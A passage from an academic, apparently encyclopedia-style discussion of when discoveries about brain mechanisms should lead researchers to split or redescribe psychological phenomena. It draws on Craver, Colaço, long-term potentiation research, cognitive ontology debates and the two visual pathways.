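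4. An instance of a natural kind, meaning a category that reflects a real division in the world, has exactly one mechanism. If a supposed instance has two, there are really two kinds.
5. So declarative and procedural memory are two kinds of memory.

Craver calls the fourth premise "No Dissociable Realization". Colaço discusses two later books with similar ideas, Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) and Craver and Darden's *In Search of Mechanisms* (2013). A lumping error treats several phenomena with different mechanisms as one, and a splitting error treats one phenomenon as several. Researchers who find different mechanisms behind instances they had classed together, called discrepant mechanisms, may have made a lumping error. Bechtel and Richardson's thesis that models change what scientists have to explain is a related view.

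H.M.'s case supports only half of the first premise, because his surgery damaged his declarative memory and spared his procedural memory. Supporting the other half requires people with damaged procedural memory and intact declarative memory. Researchers now link procedural memory to the basal ganglia, a group of structures that H.M.'s surgeon left intact.

Work by David Plaut casts doubt on the second premise. Plaut argued from artificial neural networks that damage can disrupt two categories of memory independently even when one network handles both. If he is right, independent disruption does not prove that there are two mechanisms. Craver mentions this work, but to make a different point.

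### Kidneys, mice and the self

Craver's main concern is the fourth premise, because it seems to prove too much. A circle looks up to 30 percent larger among small circles than among large ones, yet people reaching for a poker chip in the central circle's place open their finger and thumb by the right amount. A patient, DF, whose brain was damaged by carbon monoxide, cannot recognize shapes by sight but can put a letter through a mail slot without error. Conscious recognition and the visual guidance of the hand therefore seem to have different mechanisms. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran concluded that the single self, which supposedly does both, is an illusion.

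A mouse contains countless mechanisms, so the same reasoning would imply that it is really many kinds of thing, which nobody believes. Craver therefore applies the premise only to activities, such as remembering, and not to entities, such as mice, hearts and, in his view, the self. Ramachandran could object that counting the self as an entity assumes what he denies, but the restriction is plausible for mice.

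Even for activities, having two mechanisms may not be enough to show that there are two phenomena. Disease can disable one kidney and leave the other working, yet both perform the same kind of blood filtering. Craver concludes that researchers should split an activity only if they can also tell the kinds apart by their triggers, their roles or their histories. Declarative and procedural memory meet this condition. People acquire declarative memories by hearing facts or living through events and use them in conversation and reminiscence, whereas they acquire procedural memories by doing things.

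Colaço quotes Craver's phrase that dissociating mechanisms "mandates splitting kinds" as if Craver were recommending it. In the 2004 paper, Craver uses the phrase to explain what the premise asserts, then argues that the premise needs limits. Craver's position, at least in that paper, is therefore closer to Colaço's than Colaço suggests.

### Suspending judgment

Colaço objects that two different mechanisms can start under the same conditions and give the same result. Since a characterization consists of a list of features and conditions, a single one would then be accurate for both mechanisms, and finding the second would not reveal a mistake in it.

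Suppose two factories each have a steam engine that holds a steady speed, one controlled by a governor and the other by a worker with a hand on the valve. A visitor will find two mechanisms, but "the speed shifts briefly when the load changes, then settles" may be true of both engines. Finding two mechanisms is still a good reason to run more tests, because a worker, unlike a governor, gets tired. If the second engine's speed starts to wander late in a long shift, the visitor should describe the two engines differently because of that change in speed.

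Colaço distinguishes rejecting a characterization from suspending judgment about it. Researchers who reject a characterization stop trying to save it and look for a new one, while those who suspend judgment keep investigating the old one because the evidence they have considered does not settle the matter. He thinks discrepant mechanisms typically justify only suspending judgment. To reject a characterization, researchers need evidence that the features it lists do not occur under the conditions it lists, or that they occur under other conditions.

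He adds that redescription requires replacing the old description as well as rejecting it. Someone who learns that one engine has a governor and the other a worker does not yet know what the two new descriptions should be.

### Long-term potentiation

Colaço tests his view on long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting increase in the strength of the junction, or synapse, where one neuron can excite another. Many neuroscientists think LTP underlies learning. Craver and others who write about mechanisms often use it as an example.

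*Long-term potentiation in the hippocampus* (Bliss, Collingridge and colleagues, 2018) traces the research to Oslo in the mid-1960s, where Terje Lømo was sending rapid trains of electrical pulses along a bundle of fibers leading into the hippocampus of anesthetized rabbits. He noticed that later pulses produced a larger and faster response than before, and that the change could last for hours. Earlier researchers had mostly seen increases that faded within minutes, which is too short for a memory.

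Tim Bliss joined the laboratory in 1968, and the two men studied the effect systematically. At first they sent trains of pulses into one side of the brain and only single test pulses into the other. The response grew on the side that received the trains, but they worried that the trains had made the electrode more effective rather than changing the synapses. So they added a second electrode to deliver the trains to some of the fibers. The first electrode now delivered only test pulses, both to these fibers and to others that received no trains. The response grew only in the pathway that had received the trains, so a change in the test electrode could not explain it.

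Bliss and Lømo measured three things: the strength of the response at the synapses, the size of the spike produced when many cells fired together, and the delay before that spike. Sullivan, in *Long-term potentiation*, gives their results, published in 1973:

| Change after the trains of pulses | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| Stronger response at the synapses | 43% |
| Larger spike | 40% |
| Shorter delay | 57% |
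| All three together | 29% |

Bliss and Lømo suggested that two independent mechanisms were at work, one that made the synapses more effective and another that made the receiving cells easier to excite. So Colaço is not quite right that nobody was trying to explain LTP at this stage. But the correction supports his argument, because Bliss and Lømo suspected two mechanisms and still reported one phenomenon. Their results are harder to reconcile with his account of characterization, on which features should occur together regularly, because these three did so in fewer than a third of the experiments.

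In the same year, Bliss and Tony Gardner-Medwin produced the effect in awake rabbits, where it could last for days. Potentiation evidently did not depend on anesthesia, and they could correct the description of the conditions under which it occurred without knowing how it worked.

### The early and late phases

The mechanism began to emerge in 1983, when Graham Collingridge and colleagues published an experiment with a new drug that blocks the NMDA receptor. This is one of several types of receptor for glutamate, the chemical that carries the signal across these synapses. The drug prevented new potentiation but had little effect on ordinary signals or on existing potentiation. The NMDA receptor therefore seemed to trigger potentiation without being needed to maintain it.

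Later work showed that magnesium blocks the NMDA receptor's channel when the receiving cell is quiet, so glutamate alone cannot open it. A rapid train of pulses excites the cell enough to drive the magnesium out. Calcium then flows in and starts reactions that strengthen the synapse, partly by adding AMPA receptors, which carry the ordinary signal.

Klaus Reymann and colleagues in Magdeburg learned to keep slices of hippocampus stable for more than ten hours, when most such experiments lasted an hour or less. They found that three trains of pulses, spaced apart, could produce potentiation that lasted more than ten hours. Part of this potentiation disappeared if a drug stopped the cells from making new proteins. Researchers began to distinguish an early phase that does not need new proteins from a late phase that does.

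Researchers now had two mechanisms behind what they had described as one phenomenon, LTP. If two mechanisms were enough to justify a split, they should have made one, but in 1993 Bliss and Collingridge wrote that any distinction could only be tentative. In 1998 Emily Huang argued that the phases need different stimulation and last for different lengths of time, but she still suggested treating LTP as a single phenomenon that changes over time.

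By 2018 Bliss and Collingridge were much more confident, and with Reymann and Richard Morris they proposed replacing "early" and "late" with LTP1 and LTP2. The timing of the stimulation distinguishes the two, not their duration, since LTP1 can last from one hour to many. A single train, or several close together, produces LTP1. Spacing the same trains a few minutes apart adds LTP2. "Late" is a misleading name for LTP2 because the need for new proteins begins soon after the second train.

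Colaço sees this as a debate about features and conditions that discoveries about the mechanism prompted but could not settle. He adds that the new distinction helped clarify the mechanism. For example, the enzyme PKA is necessary for LTP2 but apparently not for LTP1 in one well-studied pathway. Two laboratories that space their stimulus trains differently could therefore disagree about PKA even if both did their experiments correctly.

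This reading is right about much of the debate, but it omits how Bliss and colleagues define LTP1 and LTP2. They use the timing to predict when LTP2 will occur, but they define the two by whether they need new proteins, which is a fact about the mechanism. Spaced trains produce a mixture of the two, and the experimenter sees one large potentiation until a drug removes the part that depends on new proteins. Nobody would have divided the potentiation this way without some knowledge of the mechanism.

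### Potentiation without the NMDA receptor

Researchers reacted differently when, in 1986, Eric Harris and Carl Cotman found that drugs blocking NMDA receptors do not prevent potentiation at the mossy fibers, another pathway in the hippocampus. Later experiments showed that this pathway relies on other glutamate receptors. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had divided hippocampal LTP into a form that depends on NMDA receptors and a form that does not.

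Sullivan thinks the researchers she quotes were following something like Craver's fourth premise. One of her quotations supports this well. In 1992 Ursula Staubli inferred two phenomena directly from two mechanisms, writing that potentiation at the mossy fibers differs from LTP in its mechanisms "and thus is a wholly different form of synaptic plasticity".

Colaço emphasizes later papers. In 2004 Robert Malenka and Mark Bear said that LTP is not a unitary phenomenon and asked researchers to state which synapses they were studying and how they had triggered LTP. In 2008 Dimitri Kullmann and Karri Lamsa described synapses where the stimulation that triggers the familiar form of LTP prevents potentiation. This is the kind of evidence Colaço requires, because the same condition produces one phenomenon and blocks the other.

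But his evidence is less clear than he makes it seem. He treats researchers' interest in the "induction" of LTP as interest in its precipitating conditions, though in this field the word also covers the receptors that start the process. Bliss and colleagues, for instance, discuss the NMDA receptor under the heading "Mechanisms of Induction". So when researchers say that two forms of LTP differ in their induction, they may mean the pattern of pulses, the receptor or both.

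The record therefore does not show that researchers always waited for evidence about features and conditions. Colaço could still say that they should have waited. Staubli's inference might have been too quick, even though later work supported a division.

Craver's premise concerns one instance with two mechanisms, such as the mixture of LTP1 and LTP2 that spaced trains produce. The mossy fibers pose a different problem, because potentiation there has a different mechanism from potentiation elsewhere. Philosophers call this multiple realization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the example of pain, which might be a brain state in a mammal and an electronic state in a suitably programmed computer. Anyone who accepts that both could be pain accepts that one phenomenon can have different mechanisms in different places. This supports Colaço's caution about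 the mossy fibers but does not help with the mixture.

### Whether H.M. was evidence about behavior

According to Craver, psychologists distinguished declarative from procedural memory before H.M.'s case, which seemed to remove any remaining doubt. Colaço argues in a footnote that the case is not an example of splitting a phenomenon based on its mechanisms. Researchers had learned that procedural memory did not need the hippocampus, but they told the two kinds apart before they could explain either.

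In one test, H.M. traced the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over several days, although each day he had no memory of having done it before. His behavior alone shows that a person can acquire a skill without remembering the practice, and a patient with the same pattern and unknown brain damage would have shown it equally well. Because researchers knew what the surgeon had removed from H.M.'s brain, they also learned that remembering the practice depends on the hippocampus and acquiring the skill does not.

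We can also imagine evidence of a difference in location without evidence of a difference in behavior. Suppose scans showed that people used different brain regions to memorize the names of birds and the names of fish, but that they learned both in the same way, forgot them at the same rate and used them for the same purposes. Few psychologists would conclude from this alone that there are two kinds of memory. They would more likely look for a difference in performance that they had missed, as Colaço recommends.

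Still, H.M. would not have behaved as he did if his hippocampus had been intact. In a healthy person, skills and memories of practice develop together, so one can seem to depend on the other. Researchers may need to damage or disable a part to discover a feature of the phenomenon, so they often look for mechanisms and check their characterization of the phenomenon in the same experiment.

### When the aim is to intervene

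Colaço says his view suits researchers' practical aims. Someone who wants to use a phenomenon to change something else needs to know what triggers it and what effects it has. If two instances are alike in both respects, giving them different names is counterproductive.

That is reasonable for someone who wants to start the phenomenon but less so for someone who wants to stop or repair it. In the 1980s Morris and others infused rats' brains with a drug that blocks NMDA receptors. At a dose that also blocked LTP, the rats had trouble learning a location in a pool of water but could still learn a visual discrimination task. A researcher who used the same drug to prevent potentiation at the mossy fibers would fail, however similar the potentiation looked. Similarly, a factory owner who wants an engine to run faster has to know whether to adjust the governor or talk to the worker.

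The drug also raises a problem for Colaço's distinction between mechanisms and conditions. He follows Craver and Darden in counting whatever blocks a phenomenon as an inhibiting condition. If the drug is one, the two forms of LTP have different inhibiting conditions, and Harris and Cotman had already found the kind of evidence he asks for. Almost any two mechanisms with different parts would also differ in their inhibiting conditions, because there is usually some way to disable one but not the other. Discrepant mechanisms would then nearly always justify a new characterization.

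Colaço could avoid this by counting only external circumstances, such as the pattern of incoming pulses, and leaving out interference with the mechanism's own parts. This is probably what he has in mind, since he writes about mechanisms that respond to different external causes. He could then say that a researcher who wants to block LTP needs two explanations of one phenomenon. That is coherent, but it makes the dispute partly about labels, since researchers will use the same drugs whether they call it "LTP, which has two mechanisms" or "two kinds of LTP".

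### What Colaço concedes

Colaço writes that knowledge of mechanisms would be enough to reject a characterization if researchers discovered that the conditions that start one of the mechanisms cannot occur together with the conditions the characterization lists. He thinks such cases are unusual, because researchers can often learn what a mechanism is made of without learning what starts it or what it produces.

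LTP suggests that it may be less unusual than he thinks. The NMDA receptor passes calcium only when the receiving cell is already excited. Some synapses instead use a type of AMPA receptor that also admits calcium, but does so best when the cell is quiet. Anyone who knew this could have guessed that the two receptors would need opposite conditions to trigger potentiation, and Kullmann and Lamsa describe such a contrast. It still took an experiment to confirm the guess, since other parts of the cell might have interfered. But someone who knew about the receptors would have had both a reason to doubt the old description and an idea of how to change it.

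The concession therefore matters most where researchers understand how a mechanism starts. A brain scan that shows activity in two regions gives little evidence of what would activate either one, so Colaço's advice to suspend judgment seems right in that case.

### Who decides what counts as one mechanism

The argument for splitting also assumes that researchers can tell when they have found two mechanisms. In *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, Craver (2009) argues that human conventions partly determine whether two mechanisms are of the same type and where one mechanism ends and another begins.

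Sullivan explains that no two people have the same hippocampus, since hippocampi differ in shape, number of cells and the connections between them. If the description were detailed enough, every person would have a different mechanism, and Craver's fourth premise would require a separate kind of memory for each of them. But a description can also be so abstract that it hides differences that matter. Craver thinks the right level of detail depends on the problem. Doctors who want to prevent HIV infection, for example, distinguish between transmission through sex and through shared needles, while doctors who treat the infection can often ignore the difference.

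LTP researchers have faced this choice constantly. By 2004 they had published more than 6,000 papers, using rabbits, rats and guinea pigs, living animals and slices of tissue, and many patterns of stimulation. Sullivan had found evidence that one chain of enzymes responds differently to different patterns, so laboratories claiming to study LTP may have been studying different things. Malenka remarked in 2003 that researchers often used this possibility as "a polite explanation for discrepancy in results". Giving every experiment its own kind of LTP would have been useless, so review articles left out many of the differences to build a single model. Sullivan worries that these articles may have combined results from different mechanisms, in which case the model might describe none of them accurately.

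Colaço accepts that conventions matter but replies that researchers can have one standard for describing LTP and another for explaining it, and that the second need not determine the first. This defends his main claim, but his own method still requires choices about detail. If one potentiation lasts an hour and another lasts ten, researchers have to decide whether that is a different feature or ordinary variation. Colaço grants that there is no sharp line between accurate and inaccurate characterizations.

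One practical advantage of testing features and conditions is that researchers who disagree about how finely to divide mechanisms can still check whether a given train of pulses strengthens a given synapse. Colaço quotes Roger Nicoll, a leading LTP researcher, as saying that the key experiments were easy to reproduce. But Sullivan quotes a 2015 review in which Michel Baudry and colleagues complain of an apparent lack of reproducibility and attribute it to differences between laboratories' protocols. When protocol differences are the cause, researchers have to specify the conditions more exactly before they can tell whether they disagree about the phenomenon.

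## Redrawing psychological categories from brain evidence

The effects of H.M.'s surgery supported a distinction between kinds of memory that psychologists had already drawn from behavior. Brain scans more often cast doubt on such distinctions, because tasks that psychologists class as different often activate the same regions. Some neuroscientists have concluded that psychologists categorize mental functions incorrectly. A theory's cognitive ontology is the set of mental functions it assumes, such as attention, working memory and face recognition. Since about 2005, philosophers and neuroscientists have argued over how much brain evidence should change it.

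### Why regions and functions do not match

A region on the underside of the brain, the left posterior lateral fusiform gyrus, is more active when people look at words than when they look at checkerboards. In 2000 Laurent Cohen and colleagues therefore assigned it the function of identifying the visual forms of words. Klein's *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses* lists findings that do not fit this function. The region is more active when people name pictures than when they read the names of objects, and it also responds when they name patches of color or decode words in braille.

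This makes it risky to infer from activity in the region that someone is identifying a word. Neuroscientists call this step reverse inference. If *F* is the function and *R* is activity in the region, Bayes' theorem gives the probability they need:

*p*(*F* | *R*) = *p*(*R* | *F*) *p*(*F*) / [*p*(*R* | *F*) *p*(*F*) + *p*(*R* | not *F*) *p*(not *F*)]

Suppose one task in five involves identifying words, and a brain region is active in 80 percent of those tasks and 40 percent of the others (all three figures are invented). If the region is active, the probability that the task involves identifying words is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.32), or one in three. If the region were active in only 5 percent of the other tasks, the probability would be 0.16/(0.16 + 0.04), or four in five. The inference from activity to word identification is therefore stronger when the region rarely responds to other tasks.

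A single function also tends to involve many regions. This is unsurprising for a complex skill, and the neuroscientists Steven Petersen and Julie Fiez remarked that nobody should look for a "tennis forehand area", because a forehand combines many simpler operations. But attention and memory also involve many regions. *Language and/or memory* (2025) cites this many-to-many mapping between regions and functions as one reason why researchers still have no agreed list of mental functions.

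The mismatch found in scans of healthy people also appears in patients with brain damage. *Beyond one-to-one mappings* (2026) linked patients' scores on neuropsychological tests to the location of their brain damage, and most links were many-to-many. But the patterns became more varied with a stricter threshold for a link, so some of the overlap consists of weak associations.

Some of it may also come from averaging across people, which can blur neighboring regions together, as in studies of language. *Brain activation during cognitive control tasks differs substantially between people* (2025) presents about 12 hours of data from two people who performed 22 tasks. Their activity patterns differed substantially but were largely reliable within each person. *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs* (2026) describes closely interleaved patches of different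 networks in the lateral prefrontal cortex. Better maps may therefore restore some one-to-one matches, but it is too early to say how many.

### A more abstract name

Cathy Price and Karl Friston, who started the current debate in 2005, attributed failed localizations to the labels used for psychological functions. They argued that a region's anatomical connections are fixed and limit what it can do, so each region should have one function that explains every task in which it is active. A 2026 study, *Connectivity and function are coupled across cognitive domains throughout the brain*, supports the claim that connections limit function, with data on 33 domains. It does not follow that each region has only one function, because a region with fixed connections may still do several things.

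Klein illustrates Price and Friston's idea with a piece of software that computes Fourier transforms, which break a signal down into its frequencies. An image program uses it to find fine detail it can discard, and an audio program uses it to separate channels. The software has two functions if we describe it by these uses, but only one if we describe it by the operation it performs. For the fusiform region, Price and Friston proposed the label "sensorimotor integration". They also wanted to drop specific labels such as "word form identification", because they thought that recognizing a word depends on interactions among several regions. With the right labels, researchers could predict the function from the region and vice versa.

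Klein objects that nearly all of the cortex integrates sensory and motor information at some level of abstraction. The label does not explain why this region rather than another is active in reading, and it is hard to think of a theory of reading that it would rule out. Klein compares the region to the pistons in a truck with an engine brake. Normally the pistons drive the wheels, but when the driver engages the brake, the wheels drive the pistons, which compress air and slow the truck. Klein says the most general description of the pistons' job is that they speed the truck up, slow it down or keep its speed steady, a description that also fits everything else under the hood.

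The piston example seems to show less than Klein intends. One can also describe a piston as transmitting force between the gas in a cylinder and the crankshaft, which is true of both uses and false of the battery and the radiator. An abstract label can be informative if it names an operation that most other parts do not perform, but "sensorimotor integration" does not name one. This counts against Price and Friston's example more than against their strategy.

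Their strategy also changes less than it seems to. It revises the list of operations inside the brain, but the phenomenon to be explained is still reading, with the same features and conditions as before.

### Reuse and context

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Michael Anderson thinks researchers should have expected the mismatch. On his theory of neural reuse, the brain usually acquires a new ability by combining existing circuits in a new way, while those circuits keep their old uses. Reading is an example, because writing is too recent for evolution to have produced a region for it. The theory predicts that a typical region will serve very different kinds of task, and that more recent abilities, such as language, will use more widely scattered regions than older ones, such as vision, because more circuits were available for reuse when they appeared. Anderson found both patterns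 in large collections of imaging experiments. If he is right, abilities differ mainly in how regions cooperate, and no relabeling will match everyday categories such as "language" or "reasoning" to individual regions.

The theory conflicts with Simon's watchmaker story, in which complex systems arise from stable, independent units. Bechtel, in *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains*, also doubts that evolution often works this way. More commonly, evolution duplicates an existing part, and the copies become specialized while remaining connected. Even mitochondria, which began as independent bacteria, now depend on proteins from their host cell.

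Bechtel describes the result as a small-world network, which mathematicians define with two measures. The clustering coefficient of a node is the share of possible connections among its neighbors that exist. A node with four neighbors has six possible connections among them, so if three exist, its coefficient is 0.5. The characteristic path length is the average number of connections on the shortest route between two nodes. If every node connects only to nearby nodes, clustering is high but routes are long. Replacing a few of these connections with random long-range ones greatly shortens the routes but hardly reduces the clustering. Brain regions in such a network can specialize, but what each one does will vary with activity elsewhere.

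Klein concludes that a region has a function only relative to the network it is working with. If the fusiform region identifies word forms when it works with the other regions used in reading, then its activity in a new reading task is evidence of word identification. Its response to patches of color doesn't count against this inference, because that response occurs in a different context.

Researchers then have to know which tasks belong to the same context. Nancy Kanwisher and her colleagues found a region that responds more to faces than to houses and interpreted it as a specialized face processor. Alumit Ishai, James Haxby and their colleagues made the same comparison but assumed that people recognize faces and houses by one distributed process, so they attributed the difference in response to different demands on that process. The scans alone could not settle which interpretation was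 right, because the two groups disagreed about whether the participants had performed two tasks or two versions of one.

Klein recommends comparing whole networks first. For example, the regions consistently active when people make moral decisions are also active when they imagine themselves in someone else's position. Klein infers that moral reasoning is a special case of this broader activity. This is itself a reverse inference, but activity in a set of regions is stronger evidence than activity in one.

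If functions are relative to context, a researcher can protect any label by declaring a new context whenever a region behaves unexpectedly. Klein's rule is therefore useful only if someone specifies the contexts before looking at the scans. The philosopher Joseph McCaffrey argues that neither Klein nor Price and Friston have a general solution, because brain regions, like genes and organs, have multiple functions in different ways. Some may perform one operation for many purposes, as the Fourier software does, while others may perform different operations in different networks. This view seems the most reasonable, although researchers must still find out which strategy applies to each region.

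### Categories built from scans

The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack has proposed a more thorough revision. In his 2010 article *Mapping Mental Function to Brain Structure*, he argues that the usual strategies may be unable to find brain regions that serve one function selectively. He calls for formal ontologies, which are explicit descriptions of mental functions that researchers can test against data.

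Agatha Lenartowicz, Poldrack and colleagues tested part of such a list in 2010. Theories of cognitive control, the ability to keep one's behavior in line with a goal, distinguish response selection, response inhibition, working memory and task switching. The researchers collected published activation patterns for each function and trained a classifier to tell them apart, with bilingual language tasks as a comparison. The classifier distinguished most of the functions fairly well but did much worse with task switching. Klein sees this as a reason to consider deleting task switching from the list. The other functions' patterns also overlapped, even where the classifier could separate them, so none of those functions had a region to itself either.

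People reliably respond more slowly just after they switch from one task to another, regardless of what a classifier can detect in brain scans. The scans may show that no special mechanism produces this delay. If so, researchers should stop classifying "task switching" as a mental operation but still treat it as a phenomenon to explain.

A recent series of studies tests the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), a list of psychological functions that psychiatrists already use. The US National Institute of Mental Health created RDoC to organize research on mental disorders by these functions instead of by diagnosis. Experts divided the functions into domains, including cognitive systems, social processes, and positive and negative valence (roughly, responses to rewards and to threats).

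In January 2025, Quah, Jo and colleagues published *A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework*, an analysis of 84 activation maps from 19 studies with 6,192 participants. They derived new categories from 37 of the maps and tested them on the rest. The new categories fitted the activity better than the RDoC categories did on most measures. Attention, working memory and theory of mind (reasoning about what other people think) each formed a separate category, so the researchers suggested splitting RDoC's "cognitive systems" category. They did not test whether the new categories predicted behavior.

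A follow-up later in 2025 used individual brains. Quah, Madsen and colleagues, in *Refining RDoC Using Individual-Level Task fMRI Factor Models Reveals Reproducible Brain-wide Motifs*, took scans of 741 healthy young adults who had each performed seven tasks, and split them into groups of 412 and 329. For each person they had 24 maps of activity in 347 brain regions. Their best model assumes that the activity *x* of region *r* in map *j* has two main sources:

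*x*ᵣⱼ = *λ*ⱼ*g*ᵣ + *μ*ⱼ*f*ᵣ + *e*ᵣⱼ

Here *g*ᵣ is the region's score on a general factor that all the maps share, and *f*ᵣ is its score on a factor shared only by maps in the same category. The weights *λ*ⱼ and *μ*ⱼ say how strongly map *j* reflects each factor, and *e*ᵣⱼ is what remains unexplained. (A map can also belong to more than one category, which adds further terms.) The researchers compared categories derived from the scans with categories assigned in advance from RDoC. The average results for the larger group were:

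| Measure of fit | New categories | RDoC categories | Common standard for an acceptable fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA (lower is better) | 0.159 | 0.207 | Below about 0.08 |
| CFI (higher is better) | 0.789 | 0.613 | Above about 0.90 |

The new categories had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers derived them from the same scans and could do so separately for each person. They therefore also applied factors from one group to the other, and the new model still fitted better. But neither model fits well by the usual standards, so the results are better evidence against RDoC's categories than for the replacements.

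The behavioral results are weaker. The researchers found recurring patterns among the new factors and tested whether people whose brain activity resembled a pattern performed better. Among 962 people, resemblance to one pattern predicted accuracy on a working memory task (coefficient 0.115), and resemblance to another predicted accuracy on a reasoning task (0.088). If we read these coefficients as correlations, each pattern accounts for about 1 percent of the differences in accuracy between people. The researchers did not test RDoC's categories this way, so this version does not show that the new categories predict behavior better than the old ones.

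In a revised version, *Refining RDoC Using Individual-Level Task fMRI Factor Models*, Quah, Pirzada and colleagues added a second dataset that included people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. How closely people's brain activity resembled the new patterns was related to the severity of their symptoms, while RDoC's categories had weaker links to severity or none. Models derived from behavioral measures also outperformed RDoC's in both datasets. This suggests that RDoC's categories are poor, but it doesn't support deriving categories from the brain, because those models came from behavior. The symptom result is better evidence for the brain-based categories and is therefore the more important one to replicate.

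Categories built from brain scans still depend partly on the old categories, because researchers can only analyze the tasks that people performed in the scanner, and psychologists designed those tasks with the old categories in mind. In the January 2025 study, the general factor covered much of the visual cortex, probably in part because most of the tasks used pictures. A different selection of tasks might have produced different factors.

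### Keeping the psychological categories

Someone who prefers the existing categories can question why mental functions should match parts of the brain. Sorting is a useful category for explaining what a computer does, but the computer's processor has no sorting part. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording made a related point in 2017 by applying the methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor that ran video games. Disabling some transistors stopped only one game. These transistors performed simple operations that many programs could use, although a neuroscientist might have concluded that they were specific to that game.

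On this view, a psychological category is worth keeping if it predicts what people do, how fast they do it, and what errors they make. For example, psychologists derived the "Big Five" personality traits, which include extraversion and conscientiousness, from questionnaires given to thousands of people. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* (2025) points out that these traits do not map robustly onto brain structure. Few psychologists would drop extraversion for that reason, because it still helps them predict behavior.

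The argument supports keeping categories that predict behavior, but not those kept out of habit. Critics such as the neuroscientist György Buzsáki complain that much of the current list goes back to William James's 1890 textbook. The argument is also compatible with brain evidence suggesting distinctions that nobody had looked for in behavior, as happened with vision.

### The two visual pathways

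In 1983 Mortimer Mishkin, Leslie Ungerleider and Kathleen Macko argued, mainly from experiments on monkeys with brain damage, that seeing involves two activities, though it feels like one. Monkeys with damage to the lower temporal lobe had trouble telling patterns apart and recognizing objects they had seen before, while those with damage toward the back of the parietal lobe had trouble using a landmark to choose where to respond. One pathway runs from the visual areas at the back of the brain down to the temporal region, and another runs from the same areas up to the parietal region. Researchers soon called them the "what" and "where" pathways.

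Recordings from single cells helped explain why the brain might separate recognizing objects from locating them. Cells far along the temporal pathway respond to an object anywhere in a large part of the visual field. This helps the brain recognize a cup wherever it appears, but it discards information about where the cup is.

Haxby and colleagues then looked for the two pathways in healthy people. They measured blood flow in the brain while participants matched either faces or the positions of dots, and subtracted the flow during a simple control task. Matching faces increased activity along the route to the temporal lobe in every participant, and matching positions increased it in the upper parietal lobe in most.

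Computer models provided some evidence that the division between identifying and locating objects is efficient. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Andrew Barto built a neural network containing three smaller networks of different sizes, and it learned which to use for naming an object and which for locating it. It came to use the smallest, which had no intermediate layer, for locating and the largest for naming. A single network trained on both tasks performed worse because learning one interfered with learning the other.

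Behavioral evidence came last. Earlier studies had suggested that people who are quick at one mental task are about equally quick at others, which would be unexpected if there were two systems. But psychologists had not chosen the tasks in those studies to separate identification from location. In 1996, Sandra Hale and colleagues used tasks that did, and found people who were relatively better at one or the other. Knowledge of the brain had prompted researchers to look for this difference in performance, and Colaço thinks discoveries about the brain should lead to a new characterization in this way.

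By 1995, a year before that study, David Milner and Melvyn Goodale had already revised the description of the parietal pathway. Their main evidence was DF, the patient who could not recognize shapes but could turn a letter to the angle of a slot and post it. Orientation is a property of an object, so on the "what" and "where" account it should have been lost along with shape. Milner and Goodale concluded that the parietal pathway uses orientation and size, as well as location, to guide movements. Patients with parietal damage can show the reverse problem, describing an object correctly but reaching for it badly. Milner and Goodale kept the two proposed pathways but distinguished them by what each uses information for, instead of by the kind of information it processes.

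The two-pathway account is probably incomplete. The pathways exchange signals at many points, and some cells keep responding after experimenters block the input they were thought to depend on. In *Two 'what' pathways for action and object recognition*, Wurm and Caramazza propose a further pathway on the side of the brain for recognizing actions.

Cummins, Poirier and Roth go further, proposing that vision is a loose collection of modules. If they are right, "the visual system" may be only a name for everything that gets its input from the eyes. The modules need not contribute to a single job, just as kitchen appliances share an electricity supply but do separate jobs.

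DF's ability to act without recognizing shapes supports this proposal, but DF's mistakes are evidence against an extreme version of it. DF could pick up a tool deftly but often grasped it in the wrong place for use, because choosing the right place requires recognizing the tool. An ordinary action such as picking up a hammer to drive a nail therefore needs both pathways. The number of visual systems depends on how often both pathways are needed together, and this may differ from one ability to the next.

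## When redescription changes the subject

Neuroscientists who can't find the parts of a single visual system can propose instead that vision is a loose collection of modules. A critic may ask what stops researchers from changing what they are looking for whenever a search fails. If nothing does, no search can count as a failure, and they may never answer their original question.

The complaint that no search can fail resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's famous objection that a claim compatible with every possible result is uninformative. A search for one particular mechanism can still fail. But if researchers can redescribe the phenomenon freely enough, nothing can refute the claim that *some* part of a system matches *some* description of what the system does, because every part has effects and they can always describe the system by those effects. For example, Gregory's radio hums without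 its resistor, so a researcher could redescribe the radio as suppressing hums and the resistor as the part that does it.

Luck makes this worse. Suppose researchers try *k* descriptions of a behavior, and each has a 5 percent chance of matching the activity of some part by accident. If these accidents are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

If each description independently has a 5 percent chance of matching by luck, the chance that at least one matches is 40 percent for ten descriptions and 64 percent for twenty. Researchers who report only the description that matched will seem to have found a mechanism.

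The complaint about the original question is separate, because a new description can be accurate but not be about what people wanted to know.

### An unnoticed change of target

Colaço, in *The Problem of Explaining Shifting Targets*, describes an error with three conditions:

1. Someone sets out to explain one thing.
2. While explaining it, they shift to something manifestly different.
3. They treat the result as an explanation of the original thing, because they don't recognize the difference.

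The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once tried to explain why politicians so often commit adultery. It took him some time to see that he could instead explain why the press reports politicians' affairs more often than other people's.

On Colaço's account, two targets are manifestly different if there could be evidence for one that is not evidence for the other, and if they involve different contrasts. A contrast is the "rather than" part of a question, as in why lead melts at about 327°C rather than at 1,085°C, as copper does. Explaining why metals melt at all would not answer that question.

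In Colaço's main example, nutrition scientists wanted to explain a correlation between cancer rates and the amount of turmeric in national diets, such as those of India and the United States. Their original target was therefore a claim about food, that eating or drinking turmeric prevents cancer.

To find out how turmeric might prevent cancer, researchers tested curcumin, a chemical in turmeric, on cells in laboratory dishes. They proposed that it inhibits enzymes involved in inflammation, hinders tumors from spreading and growing blood vessels, and causes cancer cells to die. This may all be true, but it only explains what curcumin does once it reaches a cell. Turmeric contains little curcumin, and skeptics doubt that enough of what people swallow reaches the rest of the body. Popular articles and some scientists still cite these mechanisms to explain why eating turmeric prevents cancer.

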